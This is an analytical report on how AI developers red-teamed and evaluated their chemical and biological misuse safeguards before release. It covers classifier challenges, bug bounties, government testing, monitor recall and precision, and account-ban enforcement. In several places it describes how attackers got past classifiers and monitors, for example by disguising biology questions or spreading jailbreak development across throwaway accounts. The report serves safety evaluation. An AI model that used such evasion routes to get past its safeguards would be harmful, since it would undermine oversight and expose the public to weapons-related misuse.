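From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a newer version of the classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get past the classifiers on eight such questions in order. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they held more than 300,000 conversations and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

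Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got past all eight. All four did so in the last two days, after the system had held for five. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because its finder had to feed in part of the last answer. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

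In its later safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The winning methods also did not work on every question without further effort. After answering seven questions, the winners still needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

Anthropic pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have studied the attacks and retrained the classifiers. The grader declined to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question. After a review, Anthropic concluded that 0.26 per cent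 of all submissions would have had a different outcome, and it re-graded the two people who had stopped at the last question.

However, the contest lasted only a week, while Anthropic's own threat model includes someone who works with an AI system for weeks or months. In February, the first complete success came on the sixth day. The contest showed that a usable version of the classifiers could make a universal jailbreak difficult but not impossible.

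### The classifiers closest to release

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on CBRN topics. The programme ran until 18 May, four days before Claude Opus 4 was released, so Anthropic had little time to act on anything participants found at the end.

Of the human tests, this one most closely resembled real misuse, and Anthropic published the least about it. Anthropic reported that the jailbreaks found through the bounty and other red-teaming in most cases produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would give, "but this has varied". It did not publish how many people took part, how long they worked or how many questions each jailbreak got the model to answer.

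*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports red-teaming results that may date from this period. The tests covered what the paper calls the last-generation system, in which an input classifier and an output classifier guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 695,000 queries, red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported taking an average of 27 hours. The set-up matches the pre-launch bounty, but the paper does not identify the tests as part of that programme or the system as the one that shipped.

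If it was the same system, the released classifiers were easier to beat than those in the February challenge, where success took 50 hours on average. The comparison is rough because one figure is self-reported, the other is Anthropic's estimate, and the participants and questions differed. Four universal jailbreaks are still hard to reconcile with a claim that attackers would rarely find one. They fit better with Anthropic's narrower claim that it could find and repair them.

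Government testers also attacked the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated several versions before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic said their key findings helped it strengthen its defences.

For the release candidate itself, the published numbers come from automated tests. One group measured coverage, the share of questions on a dangerous subject that the classifiers blocked at either the prompt or the answer:

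| Question set | Blocked by the release candidate |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of stand-in questions about weapons-related knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory questions | 72.3% |
| Questions from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |

The first two figures look worse than they are, because the public sets omit the most dangerous material so that they can be shared, and a classifier that blocked all of WMDP would block a good deal of ordinary biology. The 100 per cent figure is the relevant one, although outsiders cannot examine the material it comes from.

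The other group of tests measured robustness to jailbreaks. Anthropic took 25 harmful questions written by a biology expert and applied many known jailbreak transformations to make about 10,000 prompts. The release candidate blocked 99.7 per cent of them. Anthropic also replayed attacks from outside testing of an early version, keeping only those that had extracted at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gave. On that set, the prototype from the first study blocked 93.1 per cent and the release candidate 98.3 per cent, so about a quarter as many attacks got through.

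The improvement is limited evidence of the new classifier's robustness, because people had designed the replayed attacks to defeat an earlier system. A new classifier can stop all the old attacks and still have weaknesses that only someone attacking the new version will find. Sharma and colleagues had made the same caveat about their improved classifiers, which the red-teamers had not been targeting.

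The tests therefore differ in how closely they match the system that customers received, a biology-only classifier on Claude Opus 4:

| Test | Classifiers attacked | Model behind them | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | Prototype that refused about 44% of traffic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge | Later research version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical weapons | Four people passed all eight questions |
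| Pre-launch bounty | New, unreleased version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CBRN | Several methods found, no figures published |
| Automated jailbreak test | Release candidate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Biology | 99.7% blocked |

Anthropic disclosed much of this. It wrote that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the heavily tested ones and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust than the early results implied. It added that a real attacker's questions might be easier to unlock than the test questions. This is plausible, since testers in the first study unlocked one question in only four reports and another in more than 30. Anthropic also expected jailbreakers to get better at attacking this kind of system, which was still rare in early 2025.

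Testing on older models matters less than testing with smaller classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues argued that the system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers, whichever model they protect. A stronger model might still give more useful answers to someone who gets past the classifiers, and Anthropic added the new protections because Claude Opus 4 was a stronger model.

### Repairing a jailbreak

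The case for rapid repair began with research on other companies' models. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested language models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, each protected by an input filter, against six kinds of attack. They gave the defender one successful example of each kind, had a language model write up to 1,000 variants, and retrained the filter on those. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded 99.6 per cent less often, and altered versions of them 93.6 per cent less often.

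They also set conditions on relying on rapid response. The developer must notice the jailbreak and update the system before criminals can use it. Each failure must also do limited harm, so rapid response may not be enough where a single answer could cause a disaster. Attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks to get around it.

Anthropic then tried the method on its own data, about 16,000 prompts from the first study's red-teamers. It split them by date, retrained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into production could take days.

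The repair raised the classifier's false refusals on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, and each further repair of this kind may raise them again. Anthropic thought more harmless biology in the training data would fix the problem. If it did not, the company would have to choose between leaving jailbreaks open and refusing harmless questions from biologists, for whom it had set up the vetted exemptions.

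The experiment supports the claim that safeguards can be repaired quickly once the attacks are known. Both halves of the data came from the same programme, in which the same pool of participants pursued the same ten questions, so the later attacks were probably more like the earlier ones than an outsider's would be. Timing began after Anthropic already had the attacks, so the test does not measure how long it takes to notice a jailbreak that nobody reports.

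### What an attacker gets from a jailbreak

Anthropic's argument also relies heavily on the claim that even successful jailbreaks usually make the model less useful. Part of the evidence comes from the public challenge. The winning answers' average scores on its eight questions added up to 38.7 points, against 55.95 for a helpful-only model, so the jailbreaks yielded about 69 per cent of the detail. On the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic described the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher. Anthropic also noted that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so the gap partly reflects when they stopped trying.

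Cunningham and colleagues later measured more directly how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy, using ordinary science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a hard graduate-level set correctly. Under one jailbreak that fell to 32.3 per cent, and under another to 49 per cent. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could look for jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

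The most direct evidence comes from a small trial that Anthropic reported in an appendix and called preliminary. The 24 participants had backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology. Each had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They were divided into three groups of eight. One group had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans against a rubric fixed in advance.

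The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both of the others. There was no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group. Technical problems had delayed the jailbreak group, so Anthropic gave it three days instead of the two the others had. Anthropic also checked that the tool was producing answers about virology. The extra day should have helped the jailbreak group, which makes its poor result a little more convincing.

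A trial with eight people in each group can easily miss a moderate benefit. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would degrade the model as much. It still shows that a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and be almost no help to a beginner, so not every published jailbreak should be treated as a failure of the safeguards.

Anthropic's main analysis set aside threats that do not involve weeks of contact with the model, because the company expected novices to need guidance throughout. It admitted that someone might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out alone, and that it had no confident view of how likely this was. In its own trial, participants produced significantly better plans after two days with an unguarded model. Although a plan on paper is far from a weapon, this result also complicates the company's decision to set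 such threats aside.

### "Robust" and "significant obstacles"

Anthropic had promised in its policy to assess whether its deployment measures were robust to persistent misuse attempts. In the safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most salient and likely ways AI could help someone get a CBRN weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way of those uses.

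Anthropic gave several reasons why its policy did not require unbreakable safeguards. Nobody can yet quantify the risk, so it saw no basis for a numerical target. When it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them, and the commitment was meant to change that. The policy also describes its approach as "proportional" and "iterative". The most persuasive reason is that the standard's seven criteria include finding and repairing jailbreaks, which would be unnecessary if safeguards had to be unbreakable.

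The stricter readings that Anthropic considered and rejected were extreme, such as guarding against every path however unlikely, or being 100 per cent effective. The policy's own red-teaming criterion falls between those readings and "significant obstacles". It requires evidence that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract seriously useful help consistently, whereas a significant obstacle could still leave a determined attacker with a fair chance.

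The difference matters because of the word "persistent". In the public challenge, skilled people needed 33 hours or more, roughly a working week, while the attacker in Anthropic's threat model has weeks or months. By those figures, someone with the winners' skills would succeed by persisting. Anthropic can fairly answer that its threat model concerns novices, who lack those skills and would have no grader to help them. That answer covers a novice working alone, but not one who finds somebody else's jailbreak on the internet.

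Anthropic chose the stricter interpretation on one point by measuring added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, so the standard does not loosen as rival products improve.

The focus on universal jailbreaks predated the launch. Sharma and colleagues had set out the same goal, for the same reasons, in January. However, Anthropic wrote both the standard and the document that found it met, and it published its interpretation of the standard in that same document. Readers also cannot check the evidence for two of the seven criteria, because Anthropic kept its threat models and its documentation for partners' platforms internal.

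### One day in five to ten

Anthropic considered the most important threat to be a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. It expected such a jailbreak to exist on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast is the closest the company came to stating a target for its misuse safeguards.

It did not publish a calculation, but a simple one shows what the forecast requires. If each jailbreak works for d days before Anthropic notices and repairs it, and a new one appears every T days, then one is available on a fraction d/T of all days, provided that they do not overlap. Suppose that noticing and repairing take three days together. With a new jailbreak every 15 days, one would be available 20 per cent of the time. With a new one every 30 days, the figure is 10 per cent. The result changes quickly with the speed of repair:

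| Days to notice and repair | New jailbreak every 15 days | New jailbreak every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% |

Anthropic gave a range of one to ten days for adjusting the classifiers, not counting the time needed to notice a jailbreak. If each adjustment took ten days, the forecast would hold only if new public jailbreaks appeared no more than once every 50 to 100 days. The pre-release tests did not measure how often they would appear. The February challenge produced one clearly universal jailbreak in a week, but participants were offered prize money and got instant feedback, the classifiers never changed, and the finders reported their methods to Anthropic.

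Even if the forecast is correct, an attacker would have a working jailbreak on six to twelve days of a 60-day project. Anthropic assumed that such a project needs dozens of queries, which a person can send in an afternoon. The safeguards would therefore give real protection only if the attacker had to return with new questions as the work went wrong, and so got stuck whenever the current jailbreak stopped working. Anthropic's consultations with biosecurity experts suggested that attackers would need this repeated help, but the tests did not examine it.

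The figure also leaves out private jailbreaks, which an attacker finds alone or buys. These could last much longer because nobody would report them. Anthropic thought both cases unlikely, since the attacker would need to get the jailbreak well before bounty hunters or anyone else found it. It also thought the remaining routes, such as abusing a vetted customer's exemption or getting help through innocent-looking questions, were unlikely, and it supported these judgements mostly by argument. It would treat any period when the output classifiers were down and harmful answers got through as somewhat worse than a public jailbreak, and it expected such periods to be rare.

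Anthropic planned to watch for signs that its assumptions were wrong. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its case, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. It also planned a full reassessment at least once a year. It listed stronger classifiers, extra layers of defence and larger bounties as examples of possible responses, not commitments, and did not say how many days with a public jailbreak would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model. Anthropic could not know whether its forecast was right until after 22 May.

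## Tests of OpenAI's and Google's misuse safeguards before release

OpenAI's misuse safeguards for ChatGPT agent had the same three parts as Anthropic's: a model trained to refuse, automatic filters around it, and people looking for whatever got through. The filters differed in that Anthropic's classifiers scored an answer while Claude was writing it, whereas OpenAI had a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, judge each reply against a written classification of dangerous biology.

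### What OpenAI set out to block

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI described two kinds of attacker: a novice who wants to make and use a known biological threat, and an expert who wants to create, modify or use one. The novice case defines OpenAI's High capability threshold, which does not mention experts. The specialists OpenAI consulted raised the concern about experts, and the company decided to cover it before launch.

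OpenAI and its outside experts then mapped how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, and collected dozens of techniques for the different phases. They marked a step as critical if an attacker could not skip it, several kinds of attacker would face it, and AI could make a large difference to it. OpenAI concluded from this map that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. Anthropic had made much the same assumption. This assumption makes universal jailbreaks the main worry, and means that banning an attacker days after the first dangerous question may still be in time.

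OpenAI also used the exercise to sort biological content into classes:

- *Biological weaponisation* is help with hardly any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.
- *High-risk dual-use biology* is help that would make a real difference to designing, modifying, spreading, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating agent. Vaccine researchers need some of it too.
- *Low-risk dual-use biology* is general explanation that would not directly equip anyone to do laboratory work.

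OpenAI trained the model to refuse everything in the weaponisation class and never to give detailed, usable help with dual-use questions. The filters used the same classes, so both safeguards depend heavily on where the high-risk class ends and the low-risk class begins. OpenAI acknowledged that experts do not fully agree on this boundary and that some high-risk content might get through as a result. It had drawn the line conservatively and expected excessive refusals to be more common than insufficient ones.

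The classification provides little information about chemistry, although OpenAI's designation covered both biological and chemical capability. OpenAI said it prioritized biology because biological threats could be more severe. Anthropic's classifiers had a similar gap at launch, and neither company published comparable evidence for the other areas its threshold covers.

### How often the model refused

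OpenAI tested refusal training separately from its other safeguards, using two sets of prompts. People with biosafety-related PhDs wrote the first set while trying to get dangerous answers from the model. The second was a heavily filtered sample of risky and borderline questions resembling real traffic. OpenAI counted a response as safe if the model refused or kept to harmless generalities. OpenAI reported results on the same two sets in the GPT-5 card, so the models can be compared.

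| Share of safe responses | o4-mini | o3 | ChatGPT agent (release candidate) | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from biosafety PhDs | 77.9% | 82.9% | 87.9% | 92.1% |
| Filtered sample resembling real traffic | 90.5% | 89.9% | 96.9% | 95.7% |

ChatGPT agent therefore gave an unsafe answer to about one in eight of the experts' prompts, and GPT-5 to about one in thirteen. OpenAI presented these as cases that its other layers of safeguards have to handle. The improvement between models is progress, but the GPT-5 test used replayed attacks, so it has the same limits as Anthropic's replay tests.

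### How one monitor passes cases to the next

Two monitors check the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools, and its final answer. The first, a fast classifier, determines whether the text is about biology. If it is, the text goes to the second, a reasoning monitor, which assigns the response to a biological category and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI wrote that this system ran on all ChatGPT agent traffic. It also reported a "system reliability" above 99.9 per cent for both monitors, presumably the share of the time they were working.

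Recall and precision measure how well each monitor did. Recall is the share of the relevant material that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of the material it flags that is relevant.

| Monitor | Data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Prompts and answers representing ordinary traffic, with machine-made labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases that biology experts labelled by hand | 83.8% | 64.7% |

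OpenAI set the topic classifier to catch at least 95 per cent of biology content, so up to one in twenty biology items would never reach the reasoning monitor. An attacker who successfully disguised a biology question as something else would get past both monitors, although the system would still scan the tool calls and the answer.

OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on a set of hard cases that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed and questions on the border between high and low risk. The monitor missed about one in six of the dangerous items. The set served partly as a retest of the earlier failures, and the result was mixed. OpenAI did not report separate results for the old jailbreaks and the borderline questions, so readers cannot tell whether the repaired monitor caught nearly all of the jailbreaks and did worse on the other questions.

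OpenAI published no detection rate for the layers working together, but multiplying the separate figures gives a rough estimate. If the model answers 12.1 per cent of expert attacks unsafely, and the monitors together let through 1 − 0.960 × 0.838, or 19.6 per cent, then about 2.4 per cent of attacks succeed. This estimate treats the failures as independent. The true figure would be higher if tricks that get past the model also tend to get past a monitor, which may well be the case. It could be lower because the reasoning monitor's test set was deliberately difficult and each turn offers several chances to catch an attack. The estimate could be wrong by a lot in either direction.

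OpenAI also disclosed that when the monitors blocked a final answer, forbidden information could still appear briefly in the running summary of the agent's reasoning or actions. OpenAI thought these fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. It dropped this item from the list of remaining risks in the GPT-5 card without explaining whether it had fixed the problem.

### Bans and access for biologists

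Reviewers with biological expertise supplement the monitors and help decide which accounts to ban. Before launch, OpenAI rehearsed this process with two days of red-teaming traffic. The process placed every active red-teamer in the queue for high-risk human review, and OpenAI's staff banned their accounts.

The rehearsal showed that the pipeline worked from end to end, but it was an easy case. People paid to ask dangerous questions all day are far easier to spot than one person who spreads a few questions over several weeks. OpenAI wrote that it had measures against people who return with new accounts, but it published no test of them.

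OpenAI had not finished its trusted access programme at either launch. The programme would give vetted biologists detailed answers to dual-use questions while the system still blocked help with weapons. OpenAI planned to assess each applicant's biosafety practices, security and intended use. Until the programme opened, biologists faced the false alarms implied by the precision figures.

### The attacks on ChatGPT agent

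Sixteen people from OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, all with biosafety-related PhDs and earlier experience of attacking OpenAI's safeguards, tested a pre-release version of the product. Each chose a scoring guide that represented part of the threat model and tried to get as high a score as possible. They considered 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe and sent in the other 69 for review, including 25 in which the model had refused too much. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it had either patched each of these or decided on closer reading that the content was allowed, but did not say how many it had patched.

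The red-teamers attacked "early versions" of the monitors, and OpenAI did not report that they tried again after the patches.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which could be used to get past some layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also noted an advantage of this design: a monitor that reads the reasoning can take the user's apparent intent into account. FAR.AI judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

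The UK AI Security Institute began the most thorough test in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British testers could use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the private reasoning of the monitors. OpenAI also switched off account bans, as well as individual defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. These advantages, which real attackers don't have, made the search faster. They also make the number of attacks found a poor guide to how many an outsider would find.

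The institute tested OpenAI's safeguards in four rounds, so it could attack the repairs OpenAI had made after earlier rounds. It began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before release. But on release day OpenAI wrote that it would share the updated system with the institute "for further testing", so it released the last repairs before the institute had checked the final result.

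The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports over the whole collaboration, which also covered GPT-5. Some problems were in the product around the monitors, where certain configurations let dangerous text go in or come out without triggering any check. OpenAI singled out this end-to-end testing as especially useful. In Anthropic's first study, a software error had similarly let text through after a classifier flagged it. Testing a classifier by itself would not reveal either fault.

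The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access to prototypes and tested the safeguards with biological queries that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI did not publish separate results for CAISI's tests.

The product also kept changing during testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation measuring ChatGPT agent's abilities, noticed that partway through its tests the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on the affected questions dropped below o3's.

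### A test with novices

OpenAI tested directly whether the protected system would help a beginner. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering other than biology. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes on making abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. For one quiz they could use search engines and other ordinary resources, and for the other they could also use the agent. OpenAI had first tried the method on experienced red-teamers.

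| Average score | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups. It then tested whether the benefit exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. P-values this close to 1 are evidence against a large benefit, rather than just a lack of evidence for one. A modest benefit remains possible, particularly for abrin.

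The trial supports OpenAI's claim about a short session with an unskilled user. OpenAI also cited it as evidence that users could not assemble dangerous knowledge bit by bit over many sessions, but it supports that claim only weakly. In OpenAI's own threat model, the dangerous user persists for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz cannot show what that persistence would gain them. Neither topic tested was the respiratory virus around which OpenAI had built its map.

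### What changed with GPT-5

Three weeks later OpenAI used the same monitoring models to safeguard GPT-5's reasoning model. Because it was reusing the monitors, it did not test their accuracy again and reprinted the July figures. Skipping the tests is defensible, since the monitors classify text and the categories of forbidden content had not changed. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to write differently. Its new method, which it calls safe completions, trains the model to be as helpful as it safely can instead of choosing between full help and refusal. GPT-5's answers to risky questions would more often be partial, close to the border where the reasoning monitor had the most trouble. OpenAI published no check of whether this change affected the monitors' recall.

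Human red-teaming was more extensive than in July, and the systems tested were closer to the one released. All of OpenAI's own campaigns tested GPT-5's reasoning model with a prototype of the monitoring system switched on, though a minority of the work used earlier versions of the model. In one campaign, red-teamers who held or were studying for PhDs compared GPT-5's behaviour with o3's in conversations they had tried to make harmful. They judged GPT-5 safer in 60 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 53.2 to 66.9), a clear but moderate lead.

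In another test, 19 biologists with PhDs spent ten days and about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks through the API, sharing their discoveries with one another. They filed 46 reports. OpenAI judged that three contained information specific and usable enough to be of practical help with a weapon. That is about one for every 127 hours of work. OpenAI added that all three "would have been blocked" by the monitor, wording that suggests it ran the monitor on the reports afterwards and the biologists never had to get around it.

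The same is true of the figures from Gray Swan, which runs an online platform for attacking AI models. Its participants made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 high-quality jailbreaks, a success rate just under 1 per cent. OpenAI grouped the jailbreaks into six kinds, examined ten of each, and found that its monitor would have stopped 58 of the 60. It attributed the other two to errors in its grading. In the same campaign, the system blocked people trying to jailbreak it once every four messages on average.

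FAR.AI returned for 80 hours over one week, and the published accounts of the results differ. In its system card, OpenAI reported several partial weaknesses and a possible attack past the monitors that badly degraded the answers, but no method that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality output. In its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI wrote that it had been able to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability before release. Both statements can be true if the bypass gave poor answers, or if OpenAI was counting account bans among its layers and FAR.AI was not. Even so, the system card alone gives a milder impression. FAR.AI also found the new safeguards stronger than those on o3.

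OpenAI wrote that it was acting on some of FAR.AI's findings and would strengthen the system after release. The British institute had found several ways past GPT-5's refusals that did not make its answers any worse. The monitor flagged the results of all but one, which got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5 while still fixing that jailbreak, which its launch-day system card described as "being patched". OpenAI argued that anyone developing the attack would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost the account.

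OpenAI invited outsiders to attack GPT-5's biological safeguards in a new bug bounty, but applications opened on 25 August and testing was due to start on 16 September, 40 days after the model's launch (OpenAI, 2025). Participants had to keep their findings confidential.

In its September update, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three biological safeguard campaigns. CyberScoop quoted the GPT-5 card's figure of more than 9,000 hours of red-teaming on all subjects. OpenAI did not divide the biological hours between the two products or between early and late versions of the safeguards, and judging whether the safeguards were ready would require that breakdown.

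### Protection in the app and in the API

On its release day, ChatGPT agent was available only inside ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to protect only one access route. GPT-5 could be reached by several routes, and OpenAI wrote that the monitors covered all traffic to its main reasoning model, its Pro setting and its mini version. OpenAI did not list the fast model that answers most ChatGPT questions or the still smaller "nano" reasoning model, which it offered to developers. This is consistent with the policy, since OpenAI had not designated either model High.

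For the covered models, OpenAI used the same filters in ChatGPT and the API, but it responded differently when a filter caught something. In ChatGPT, it can ban the user who made the request. In the API, it often cannot see who that user is, so it introduced an optional field in which developers can pass along an identifier for each user. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biology, it would recommend the field to the developer, and it might withdraw access if the developer declined to use it. Until a developer adopted the field, OpenAI might have to ban the whole product to block one user.

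The timing of the checks also varied. OpenAI might hold back answers to users it had flagged until the monitor approved them. In other cases it might run the monitor while the model was writing and cut the answer short, so a user could see the beginning of forbidden content. OpenAI kept no copies of answers for customers with a zero-retention agreement. It still screened those answers as they were produced and could act on what it found, but nobody could search them later for jailbreaks that the monitors had missed.

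OpenAI wrote that its red-teaming had validated this system for telling developers and users apart, but the API results it published concern jailbreaks and don't measure how well the identifiers work. At launch, then, an API customer's users faced the same filters as ChatGPT's users but weaker enforcement, and OpenAI relied on enforcement when a filter failed.

### Whether the evidence supports OpenAI's claim

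OpenAI claimed that its filters, its enforcement against anyone who got past them, and its security controls met its framework's test for High models. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations" like those in place. OpenAI presented the figures above as a public summary of a longer internal report, leaving out details that could help attackers.

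Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses AI companies' safety practices. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published in August, Stein-Perlman (2025) credited OpenAI, and Anthropic still more, with a reasonable plan built around classifiers and "decent evidence that their safeguards are pretty robust". But he did not think either had published a complete and valid safety case, and he found it unclear whether some companies, which he did not name, ran their safeguards all the time.

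In the week after ChatGPT agent's release, he raised more specific doubts about it. He thought the weakest assumption was that users would not be able to jailbreak the system persistently. Testers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, so nobody outside the company knew how hard it would be to find another. He also expected banned users to open new accounts.

Later evidence partly answers this. In its September update, OpenAI reported the British institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger over the collaboration. Towards the end, an attack that got past all of them required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags while the testers were developing it. This gives some indication of how hard further vulnerabilities were to find, though OpenAI didn't report how many hours the work took. His point about multiple accounts still stands, and it matters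 more than OpenAI's argument suggests, because an attacker can spread the development work that triggers flags across throwaway accounts, then use the finished jailbreak on an unflagged one.

Teran viewed the same card more favourably. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of danger, publishing a detailed card and using outside testers. Stein-Perlman would probably not dispute much of that. He considers misuse through a developer's own service a smaller and more tractable problem than the theft of model weights, and he criticises OpenAI's evidence for its safeguards more than the safeguards themselves.

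### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's framework calls for a response plan once a model passes an alert threshold. Google described its response for Deep Think as the "implementation of planned mitigations for critical capability levels", presenting the protections as prepared in advance. These were the same kinds of protections that OpenAI and Anthropic used. The fifteen experts whose tests Google DeepMind reported had examined how much the model could help an attacker, not how well the safeguards would stop one.

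Google did not publish refusal or detection rates for these protections, the number of hours spent red-teaming them, or a description of the attacks. Stein-Perlman wrote that its report contained "almost no information about its safeguards" and did not even specify that classifiers block bad outputs. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of what companies disclose about their AI agents, noted that Google mentioned external raters in its general red-teaming of the Gemini app but did not name them.

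Google reported that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. New biological safeguards or ordinary changes in training could have caused this, so it is not evidence that the safeguards worked. Developers have good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published rates and results while withholding the methods.

Google's narrow release counts in its favour. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* used the Gemini app because Google offered no API for the model, so Google avoided OpenAI's difficulties with developers and their hidden end users. According to The Decoder, Google gave the slower version that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad only to a select group of mathematicians and researchers. Modest safeguards might have been enough for one paid app,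 but readers have only Google's conclusion to rely on.

### How much of the testing reached the shipped system

| Launch | Model that people attacked | Safeguards they faced | Published evidence on the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet; government testers also had Opus 4 | Research versions, then a new unreleased version | Automated tests of the release candidate |
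| ChatGPT agent | o3, then pre-release versions of the agent | Early versions, patched between rounds | Refusal rates for the release candidate; monitor scores |
| GPT-5 thinking | Mostly the reasoning model itself | A prototype of the monitors; later replays through the generation monitor | Refusal rates; monitor scores carried over from July |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Not published | Not published | None beyond the company's conclusion |

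GPT-5 ranks first on this measure. Human testers attacked the model OpenAI was about to sell, partly through the API customers would use, and its monitors had already run on live ChatGPT agent traffic for three weeks. ChatGPT agent ranks second because outside testers attacked the product itself, though before its safeguards were finished. Anthropic published the most detailed results of human attacks and the fullest argument about what they meant, but most of those attacks were on older models and on classifiers it later replaced with smaller ones. Google DeepMind cannot be ranked on this measure.

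OpenAI's ranking partly reflects lucky timing, since it had already launched one High model and could reuse the safeguards on the next. Its lead is also smaller than it looks in account enforcement, which matters most once a filter fails. OpenAI argued that undiscovered jailbreaks were tolerable because it would ban the people developing them, but it had turned bans off for the British testers, who found the most serious attacks. Its only reported test of enforcement before ChatGPT agent's launch was the two-day rehearsal, in which the people it banned had no reason to hide.

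## Protection of model weights against theft

Classifiers, monitors and account bans cannot stop someone who runs a stolen copy of the model on other machines. Anthropic wrote that a thief would gain "persistent and unfettered access", which would allow the long series of harmful conversations that its threat model focuses on.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that an attacker could almost certainly train away a model's refusals for less than 1 per cent of what the model originally cost to train. A developer also cannot reverse a theft. Anthropic planned to repair jailbreaks within days to weeks, and it could withdraw Claude Opus 4 if the repairs failed, but neither step would affect a stolen copy.

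### What Anthropic said it had in place

Anthropic began by listing six routes that a thief might use:

- employees' laptops and phones
- the outside software and suppliers it depends on
- its offices, including pressure on staff
- its cloud servers
- an ordinary account with limited access, which an attacker then expands
- the final step of copying the data out

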